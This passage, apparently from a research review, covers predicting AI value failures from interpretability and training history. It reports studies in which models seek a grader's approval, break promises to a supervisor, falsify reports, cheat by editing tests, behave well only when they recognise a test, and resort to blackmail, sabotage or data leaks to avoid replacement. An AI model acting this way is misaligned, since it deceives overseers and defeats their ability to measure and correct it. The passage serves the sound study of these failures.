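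Li and colleagues also found that internal evidence was most useful for predicting the rule in models unlike those used to build the predictor, although it was less accurate on those models. On models outside the sample used to build the predictor, the head test had an AUC-ROC of 0.85, while a predictor using only each model's depth, width and weight decay reached 0.95. When the new models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the sample, the head test scored 0.73 and the settings predicted no better than chance, at 0.54.

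### When a pattern works against the rule it predicts

To test whether violation-tracking heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols, which erases any attention pattern. This weakened the nesting rule in models whose heads simply attended to violations, as expected if the heads carry out the rule. Other models had sign-matching heads, which attended to violations if the string ended on one and to the remaining positions otherwise. Erasing the patterns in these models strengthened the nesting rule, so the heads had been interfering with the rule even though their presence was a sign of it.

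This surprising result holds only when the researchers classified heads by their behavior on the disputed strings. When they classified heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as someone making a prediction would have to, erasing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. About a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favoring violations on the disputed strings, which may account for some of the difference. In the question experiment, erasing the pattern changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues describe the conflict as proof that such cases exist, not as a general finding.

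Erasing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the disputed ones. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable on other strings. If so, studying a mechanism only where testing is easy could be badly misleading. For example, testers might remove a component, see no change in the assistant's refund emails and wrongly conclude that the component has no bearing on the assistant's honesty during its month in charge of the shop.

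### A dormant heuristic

The 18 models in the third cluster labeled disputed strings by their first symbol, true for an opening parenthesis and false for a closing one. They can't have been using this rule on familiar strings, where it would be right only about 75% of the time. They had apparently learned something better for those strings, but they used the cruder rule on others.

The likely source is early training. One-layer models that ended up counting often went through a stage when their accuracy on disputed strings matched the first-symbol rule. Li and colleagues propose that the circuit behind this stage was later no longer useful, and that the models learned to suppress it only on strings like those in training. All 18 models had one layer and no weight decay. With weight decay, all 60 one-layer models ended up counting, which fits the idea that weight decay removes circuits that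 are no longer useful.

The researchers inferred this dormant circuit from behavior and did not locate it in the weights, but it resembles the invented second cause of failure that had no measurable effect at the tested distances. An assistant might learn early in training to tell customers whatever pleases them, and later learn to be honest in every kind of email its developers check. High scores on those emails would be no evidence that the earlier habit was gone.

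### Causal tests or successful predictions

Huang and colleagues hold that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal how it will behave, so a mechanism has to pass causal tests before anyone relies on it. Li and colleagues would judge an interpretation by whether it predicts behavior on unseen inputs, whatever its causal role. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier form of the parentheses experiment to challenge the idea that intervention is the only basis for explanation. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers linked red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers, and a doctor can use that link without believing that hair color affects pain.

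Causal tests also have a weakness, because several explanations can pass the same tests. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a toy network in which multiple subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, and only additional tests separated them. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the output masculine could represent either "doctor" or "male". Intervening on the neuron in familiar sentences can't settle which, but a sentence about a female doctor can. Lee and colleagues want interpretations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards. They give attention-pattern analysis no credit on any of the three, which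 seems too harsh for prediction given the parentheses results.

However, readings of internal activity have a poor record when nobody has established what they predict. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* collected odd behaviors from language models and measured which prompt edits changed them. It then tested whether an AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, could predict if a given edit would matter. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, but none of the tools improved their predictions. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

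This is evidence against relying on such readings alone, but it doesn't test causal methods, since the tools could not change the activity. Most of the behaviors were also simple, and the transcript already contained the important clues. One researcher expects interpretability to be more useful where behavioral tests are hard to run, for example when a model's mistakes are too subtle for people to notice. The target situations fit this description, but the claim is also hardest to check there.

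### With only one model to study

Li and colleagues could say what a violation-tracking head predicts because they could count cases across 180 models. A developer usually has one assistant and may have no comparable models.

Causal tests remain possible in that case, but an intervention in refund emails is evidence only about refund emails, so testers would have to repeat it in every unfamiliar situation they can build. Huang and colleagues ran nearly all their experiments on a single model, and their conclusions concern that model. The weak correlation of 0.24 is the main reason for caution.

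A correlation across models is harder to replace. The developer could train many small copies of the assistant and learn which internal signs correlate with lasting honesty. But the head test became less accurate when only depth and weight decay were new, and a full-sized assistant would differ from small copies in far more ways. The developer would also have to decide when two models share a mechanism, a problem Trott returns to in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*.

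Testers with only one model can still apply the predictive standard by counting correct predictions across situations. They would write down what the known mechanism implies for each new kind of situation before running the test. A long run of correct predictions would support the mechanism for this assistant, but not necessarily for the next version. Among the parentheses models, for example, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data sometimes moved accuracy on the disputed strings by more than 90 percentage points.

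How well this works in capable models is still unclear. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad-level math problem will also solve altered versions of it. In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points) and a method based on the model's uncertainty 69% (±10 points), compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's result is barely distinguishable from chance. Neither method uses a known mechanism, and there may not be a known one for problems this hard.

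### From correct answers to values

Both main studies predict something simpler than a value. Huang and colleagues predicted whether an answer was correct, and Li and colleagues predicted which of two rules a model would follow. Neither study gave a model a reason to prefer the wrong answer. The closest case is the instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter, which a model can understand and still disobey. In that case, counterfactual simulation did worse than confidence on one shift and only slightly better on the other.

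The same method could in principle test honesty. In a minimal high-level causal model, what the assistant tells the customer would depend on whether a refund is due, and not on the shop's profit. Testers could copy "a refund is due" from one run into another and see whether the reply changes, then copy "a lie would save $10,000" and see whether the reply stays the same. They would first have to find both variables in the network. The results on MMLU also suggest that a high-level model that captures only part of the task may offer little advantage over simpler methods.

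The shifts were also modest, because Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that left the correct procedure intact, such as a new currency symbol, typos or a longer passage. Checking whether ₤12 lies between ₤4 and ₤9 takes the same two comparisons as it does in dollars. But honesty may require something different when the assistant moves from refund emails to negotiating with suppliers, because both sides of a negotiation expect some bluffing. A high-level model of honesty built from refund emails could then score a permissible bluff as a failure, or miss a kind of deception that never comes up with refunds.

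## Finding each cause of value failure and how it grows

A tester needs to understand the mechanisms behind failures as well as the mechanism behind honest behavior. The shop assistant lies in 20% of cases at distance 4, and those lies may not all have the same cause. It might misread an invoice in one case and try to please a supplier in another. Lies from different causes can increase with distance in different ways, so a curve fitted to the total may not describe any of them.

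### Adding up several causes

Let fᵢ be the share of situations in which cause i would produce a failure by itself. If the causes are independent, the system keeps to its values only when none of them strikes, so the total failure rate is

f = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).

Three causes with failure rates of 10%, 5% and 2% give a total of 16.2%, slightly less than their sum of 17%, because two causes sometimes occur in the same situation. The logarithms add exactly, so ln(1 − f) is the sum of the separate ln(1 − fᵢ). The total can look smooth even when one cause is about to dominate it, as in the earlier two-cause example.

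The total changes if the causes are linked. It is only 10%, the rate of the largest cause, if the other two cause failures only in situations where the largest does too, and it rises to 17% if no two causes ever coincide. These limits are close together near training but move apart as the rates rise. With rates of 50%, 40% and 30%, independent causes give a total of 79%, while linked ones could give anything from 50% to 100%.

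Links between causes often come from a shared condition. Suppose nobody reads the assistant's logs in 20% of situations. In those situations, each of two causes independently produces a failure half the time, and neither does so elsewhere. Each cause then has an overall rate of 10%. The formula gives a total of 19%, but the true figure is 15%. If nobody reads the logs in any situation at distance 8, both causes rise to 50%. Testers who know about the logs can predict this rise, but they couldn't predict it from two separate curves fitted against distance.

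One cause can also block another. An assistant that would cheat when unwatched may stay honest because it wrongly believes that someone is watching. Correcting that belief would make it less honest. The formula doesn't cover this case.

### Misunderstanding the situation

An assistant that intends to tell the truth will still say false things if it has the facts wrong. This is a failure of competence, but a test that compares replies with the truth will score it as dishonesty. Testers therefore have to identify these cases before they can exclude them from the value-robustness curve.

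A truth probe that has passed the checks described earlier would give the most direct internal evidence. If it scores the false statement as true, the assistant was probably mistaken. A simple behavioral test is to supply the missing fact and rerun the case. If the false statement disappears, misunderstanding was at least part of the cause.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a formal way to distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that is merely incapable. The method calculates whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, one agent walked to where its target used to be, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. The method wouldn't identify a misunderstanding, because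 an assistant with the wrong facts can act on them competently. The calculation also quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

Misunderstandings probably become gradually more common as situations become less familiar, in line with the decline that Haller and colleagues measured. The share of jobs with at least one misunderstanding can rise much more steeply as jobs get longer. If an assistant misreads something important in 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, about 63% of 100-step jobs will contain at least one such error.

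### Pursuing a proxy goal

A proxy goal leads to the same actions as the intended goal in most training situations but to different actions elsewhere. The classic example is the agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers also examined its two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them.

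The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall. Someone who examined only the critic would have correctly concluded that the agent ignored coins, but wrongly predicted where it would stop.

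The expected curve depends on how often the two goals conflict:

f_proxy(x) = β(x) × q(x).

Here β is the share of situations at distance x in which the two goals require different actions, and q is the share of those in which the system follows the proxy. Suppose the assistant has learned to please whoever it is writing to. Honesty usually pleases a customer who is owed a refund, so β is small for refund emails, but it may be large in negotiations with suppliers. The failure rate can therefore jump when the assistant moves from refund emails to negotiations, even though nothing inside it has changed.

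*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that good training scores can't rule out that an agent has learned a proxy goal if the proxy rarely conflicts with the intended goal in training. If the goals conflict in 1% of training levels, and each level is scored from 0 to 1, an agent that pursues only the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score could produce that agent.

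In their maze experiments, a simulated mouse given standard training kept going to a corner instead of to the cheese until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of training levels. In a similar game, where a dish was the proxy for the cheese, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. These percentages differ by up to tenfold even though the games are quite similar, which is a good reason not to apply one task's threshold to another.

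### Broad misalignment after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, a result known as emergent misalignment. It did so 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. When the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would write such code without being asked.

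Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) reproduced emergent misalignment by training on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after the training. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had increased, then steered the model with each one to see which affected misalignment.

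The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. The change in its activity distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. The proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and training it on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits.

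Later work supports this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that the relevant directions were already present in a 14-billion-parameter model before the bad training began. Nadaf found them by having the model read identical answers after text describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious.

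Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. This is strong causal evidence, but the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have removed the capacity to represent any bad character. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning eliminated 36% of the misalignment, possibly because the model could by then produce the same behavior in other ways.

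For the shape of the curve, the most useful result comes from adding the directions to the untouched model. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers went from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. Strength isn't distance, but persona activity could be a link between the two:

f_persona(x) = g(d(x)),

where d is the average persona activity at distance x, and g is the failure rate that this activity produces. Testers could estimate g by steering and measure d directly, although an average will hide any rare situations with very high activity. They could then notice that activity was rising while failures were still at 0.3%, too few for most tests to measure. The work by Lu and colleagues on the Assistant Axis suggests that d depends more on the subject of a conversation than on how unusual its wording is. The steering results come from one model, so g would have to be measured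 again for any other.

### Seeking the grader's approval

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and strengthens whatever produced the high scores. A model may learn to do what it predicts the grader, the automatic process that assigns the scores, will reward. The grader's approval is then a proxy goal, and one that is unusually hard to remove. The standard method is to train on situations where the proxy conflicts with the intended goal, but a model that correctly predicts the grader will score well in those situations too.

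*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures this tendency by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers wrote descriptions of fictional worlds and had a language model expand each one into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one world, the grader prefers one way of writing a list in code, and users prefer another. In a second world, these preferences are reversed. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on each world's documents and compared the code the two copies wrote.

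The documents had to describe the grader's preference as conflicting with another party's. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and the models often inferred that other parties shared it. A change in behavior could then mean that the model was trying to please the users rather than the grader. The documents also never described how AI models behave, because a model might have imitated the behavior described.

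If R is the rate at which a model writes code in style A, the result is

Δ = logit R(grader wants A, users want B) − logit R(grader wants B, users want A).

A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please one known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

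They then studied four checkpoints saved during a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they made 36 fine-tuned copies, covering three coding choices, six pairs of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over each of the other parties (the users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws) grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. Preferences between those other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

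The next experiment concerned honesty. In one world the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other they swap. The model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
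|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. The right-hand column may be the most worrying for anyone who relies on behavioral scores, because the late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when both believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested honesty only under those conditions would have seen an improvement.

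The method also gave sensible results on two models whose training by Redwood Research led them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. For one coding choice, the average shift toward the grader across comparisons rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues point out that their evidence for growth comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents might also change more than the intended belief. Models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs in complex settings, so a result of zero could mean that a model doesn't seek approval or that the method didn't work. More capable models may recognize that someone has implanted the beliefs.

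Højmark and colleagues summarize the internal evidence, which comes from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, so the representation is a cause of the behavior.

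This kind of failure should be rare wherever the grader rewards what the developers intend and the model expects to be graded. Its rate could rise suddenly where either condition stops holding. At distance 8, where no accountant can follow the books, a grader can reward only what looks honest. Oversight is therefore a better horizontal axis for this cause than unfamiliarity.

### Recognizing a test

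A model may behave well in a test because it recognizes the test. This distorts the measurement as well as the behavior. If a model recognizes a share r of the tests, the measured failure rate is

r × (failure rate when it recognizes a test) + (1 − r) × (failure rate when it doesn't).

Suppose the assistant never lies in a test it recognizes. At distance 1, it recognizes half of the tests and lies in 4% of the others, so the measured rate of lying is 2%. Situations at distance 4 are harder to imitate, so the tests look more artificial. The assistant recognizes 90% of them and lies in 20% of the others, so the measured rate is again 2%. The curve is flat, although lying has become five times as common in situations the assistant takes to be real.

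Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models treat a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and choose what they think the evaluator wants to see. That is one reason the researchers taught the beliefs through training rather than stating them in the prompt. Written reasoning may not reveal this problem, since a model might recognize a test without mentioning it, as the hidden grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 suggests. Testers can look for an internal representation of being tested and compare failure rates where it is strong and where it is weak. If the rates differ, the lower rate shouldn't go on the curve.

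### Sudden changes during training

Turner and colleagues (2025) found that adding only a single direction through fine-tuning could make a model broadly misaligned. They also reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior, along with a spike in the size of the training updates. If value failures arrive this suddenly, a smooth curve will predict them poorly.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the transition in a 14-billion-parameter model by training it alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Misalignment appeared. To look for an internal transition, they checked every few steps whether the learned direction had turned. It turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but the turn didn't match the change in the model's answers, and no similar turn occurred in the later phases.

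Their own first results also included a misleading apparent jump. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and the model then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is real but more fragile than earlier work suggested. It is therefore unclear whether a narrow window for learning it is a general feature of training or specific to particular setups.

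A jump in behavior can also come from the last step of the computation, where a model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose the score for a dishonest reply, relative to an honest one, rises from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4. The probability of the dishonest reply then rises from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Equal increases in the score change the probability most in the middle of the range.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, traced a set of real jumps to this step. They trained models to prefer one word to a near-synonym, such as "shame" to "guilt", and tracked the preference with a single number, which sometimes jumped within one training step. The jumps also occurred when the researchers froze the lists of numbers that represent the words, so changes in those lists could not have caused them. The study covers only ten sentences, but it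 shows that a sudden change in a model's output need not reflect a sudden reorganization inside the model.

Gradual internal change also appears in reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed the same features through 13 checkpoints and found that they drifted smoothly, with most of the change in about ten features.

A sudden jump in failure rate during training does not prove that the rate also jumps with distance. Training changes the model's weights, while a value-robustness curve keeps the weights fixed and changes the situation. Suppose the failure rate f at distance x follows logit f = a + 0.7x, and a few training steps raise a from −6 to −2. The failure rate rises from 0.2% to 12% at x = 0 and from 8% to 82% at x = 5, yet the curves before and after those steps are equally smooth in x. Conversely, slow and steady training could produce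 a model that fails abruptly once a sum of money passes $10,000. Evidence of a threshold in distance therefore has to come from varying the situation.

### Internal measures as early warnings

Grokking is the best-understood case of slow internal change before a jump in performance. A small network learns its training examples early but does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly does well. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that such networks add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, by turning addition into rotation around a circle.

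Knowing this, the researchers could measure how much of the rotation mechanism was present at each point in training. The mechanism grew gradually while performance on new examples still looked flat, so an observer tracking it would have expected performance to jump. Performance jumped when the mechanism was complete, and the network then removed the parts that had memorized the training examples.

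But nobody had the right measure beforehand. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. An AI system whose values haven't yet failed has no finished failure mechanism to study.

Developers might get around this by deliberately making a copy of the system fail. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature in models they had deliberately misaligned. The same feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on their main misalignment test. In another experiment, they mixed good and bad training examples, and the feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

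However, the warning didn't show how far away the threshold was. The feature had risen in both cases when 5% of the examples were bad, but misalignment appeared at 25% with bad health advice and at 75% with insecure code.

Other studies link internal activity to later behavior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's activity before the narrow training to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that changes in concept directions correlate strongly with changes in behavior across models and checkpoints.

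False alarms are also likely. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) measured changes in the overall shape of models' internal activity. In three models, this shape changed considerably during fine-tuning while the rate of refusing harmful requests stayed at 2% to 3%. A finer measure of the models' output did change, but the internal change peaked at the same time or only slightly earlier, so any warning was very short.

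All these results concern changes during training or in the training data. To warn of a threshold in distance, testers would have to track an internal measure as the situations change. An internal measure needs no answer key, so they can run the assistant on simulated accounts too complicated for anyone to grade and still see whether persona activity or grader awareness is rising. The readings are useful only if the measure still tracks the same thing on those accounts, and they can reveal only causes that someone already knows how to measure.

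### Sorting failures and fitting each cause

Testers can put these ideas together in five steps:

1. Collect the failures at each tested distance, with the internal activity from each run.
2. Propose a cause for each failure, and write down what should happen without it.
3. Remove the proposed cause and run the case again. This might mean supplying a missing fact, making the other party indifferent to the answer, or steering against a persona or grader representation. If the failure remains, try removing two causes together, because either one may be enough to produce it.
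4. Run all the situations at that distance with every known cause removed except one. The failure rate is that cause's fᵢ.
5. Fit each fᵢ against whatever drives it, then combine the fits and compare the result with the total at a distance not used in the fitting.

These invented results for the shop assistant come from 400 situations at each distance:

| Distance | Misunderstanding | Pleasing the other party | Seeking the grader's approval | Combined by the formula | Observed total |
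|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 6% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 12.0% | 12% |
| 4 | 9% | 5% | 7.5% | 20.0% | 20% |

The combined figures match the totals, so there is no sign of a strong link between the causes or of a large missing cause. Misunderstanding rises by a steady 2.5 points with each step in distance. Pleasing the other party triples when the suppliers come in at distance 3, then nearly levels off. Seeking approval is negligible at first but rises fivefold between distances 3 and 4, which is very hard to see in the total.

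Excluding the honest mistakes raises value robustness at distance 4 from 80% to about 88%, since the remaining two causes give a failure rate of 12.1%. That rate is still double the rate at distance 3, and most of the increase comes from seeking approval. The testers should vary how closely anyone checks the assistant's work while keeping the tasks the same. If the failure rate changes with the level of checking, they have found the right axis for this cause.

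Small counts need careful interpretation, since zero failures in 400 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. Steering can also disturb other behavior, so the testers should repeat each removal with a random direction, as Nadaf did. If some failures persist through every removal, nobody has identified their cause, so there is no basis for extending their curve, even if there are only two or three of them.

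## Explaining a model's values from its training

Probes, swaps and steering examine a model after it has been trained. Mechanistic understanding can also include how training produced the model. If researchers knew why particular training leads to particular values, they could use an assistant's training record to predict how it will act in situations unlike its tests. They might also be able to tell which of two equally honest assistants is more likely to stay honest.

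### Maze agents that keep their old goals

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this question with 298 simple agents that look for colored shapes in small mazes. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for each move that didn't reach it. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two goals in sequence, for 3 million steps per goal. Some mazes also contained a second object that had no effect on the reward.

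The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. Four colors and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent had 100 attempts at each pair. Training had rewarded the agents for reaching one particular object at a time, so they could easily have behaved erratically when choosing between two unfamiliar ones.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of an agent's pairs to give each object a score, much like a chess rating. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties.

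Shape usually mattered more than color. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. Agents also kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, training on the first could block agents from learning to value the second goal's other feature. For example, some agents learned to pursue another red object before they trained on red crosses. They came to value red more, and valued crosses much less than agents trained only on red crosses.

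### From a training record to a predicted choice

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, called latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers in place of a network's 4.8 million weights. It has four steps:

1. Give every color and shape a starting value. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its color and its shape.
2. Simulate training on the first goal by adjusting the ten numbers in whatever direction earns more reward. The goal's value rises until it reaches a ceiling, which is 1.43 in the fitted model.
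3. If there is a second goal, train on it starting from the values that the first one left behind.
4. Convert the final values into choices. The chance of reaching object A when A and B are both present is e^(v_A)/(1 + e^(v_A) + e^(v_B)), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

Training on one object also changes the values of others. The size of the effect depends on a table M of similarities between features, which the researchers fitted once for all the agents. For a goal with color c and shape s, the value of any feature f changes by

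(1.43 − v_goal) × (M_fc + M_fs)/(M_cc + 2M_cs + M_ss).

Consider an agent that trains on blue diamonds and then on red crosses. In the fitted model, blue starts at −0.92 and diamond at −0.65, so a blue diamond is worth −1.57 and has to gain 3.00 to reach the ceiling. The similarity table gives 4.84 for blue with itself, 3.50 for diamond with itself and 0.25 for blue with diamond. The denominator is therefore 8.84, and blue gains 3.00 × (4.84 + 0.25)/8.84, or about 1.73. The same calculation for the other features and the second goal gives these values:

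| Feature | Before training | After blue diamonds | After red crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | −0.92 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Diamond | −0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Red | −1.11 | −1.16 | −0.12 |
| Cross | −0.27 | −0.58 | 1.55 |

The second stage barely reduces the values of blue and diamond, because nothing in it penalizes the agent for valuing them. Most of the new learning changes the value of the cross shape, which the agent learns fastest because the shape has by far the highest similarity to itself (8.88).

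Now compare this agent with one that trained only on red crosses:

| Test | Blue diamonds, then red crosses | Red crosses only |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a red cross when it is the only object | 81% | 81% |
| Chooses a blue diamond when a red cross is also present | 38% | 3% |
| Chooses a blue cross when a red cross is also present | 64% | 25% |

Testing only on the final training task would not distinguish these two agents. Yet the model predicts that the first will usually choose a blue cross, which has never been its goal, over the red cross. These percentages are predictions, but a real agent with this history did keep strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on red crosses.

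Across all agents, the method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut cases, or 79.03% when the researchers left out episodes in which an agent reached neither object. A version that used only the latest goal scored 77.28% and 71.69%, so knowing the earlier training helped. Knowing its order added very little, since a version that ignored the order scored 87.10% and 78.58%. The researchers had also used these agents to fit the model, but its average error was almost the same on training histories held out from the fitting.

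The method is a theory of how preferences develop. Brown and Young tested it only against behavior and didn't look for the ten numbers inside the networks, so it could predict an agent's choices well without identifying which parts of the network to monitor.

### The same lessons with different reasons

Language models go through more stages of training than these agents. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by fine-tuning it on examples of good replies. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between the two, in which they trained models on AI-written documents that discuss a "model spec", a description of how the model should behave and why.

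In their simplest experiment, the researchers wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One spec attributed them to a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other to a fondness for American culture. The researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both identically on the cheese preferences. The model trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The other gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics and culture.

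Questions about these cheeses could not reveal which value a model had learned, because both values lead to the same recommendation. The documents supplied the missing information, but they had less effect without the cheese examples.

The researchers then tried the method on a more serious problem. In a simulated company, an AI agent that handles email discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. Qwen2.5-32B did something harmful in 68% of these tests and Qwen3-32B in 54%. After training on the documents and fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the rates fell to 5% and 7%. Fine-tuning with written reasoning but without the documents reduced them only to 48% and 14%. With far more fine-tuning examples, however, this second method matched the first on Qwen3-32B, so the documents may matter less when developers have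 plenty of good examples.

Li and colleagues also compared specs that contained the same five rules. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% when the spec added more detailed rules, and 2% when it explained the values behind the rules.

Later training can undo some of this benefit. In the ship-crew experiments by Baines and colleagues, models trained on documents about the charter followed it almost regardless of what they had to give up, unless 2% of their later examples favored profit. The documents seem to have most influence where later examples leave the intended value unclear. A developer relying on them therefore needs to know what the rest of the training rewarded.

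### What Anthropic found when it taught reasons

Anthropic had a similar problem with its own models. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests that gave it a motive and an opportunity. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, fine-tuned it on several kinds of data to see which would prevent this:

| Data used for fine-tuning | Amount, in tokens | Misaligned behavior |
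|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The AI resisted the temptation in every example of the first two kinds, so the difference between 15% and 3% can't come from the actions. It probably comes from the explanations. But the researchers had produced the better examples by giving Claude extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty, and removing them before training. Those instructions may also have improved the replies in ways unrelated to the explanations.

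The advice data are even more interesting because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in a test the AI itself has to act. But their success depended heavily on the quality of the replies. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written description of its values, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19%.

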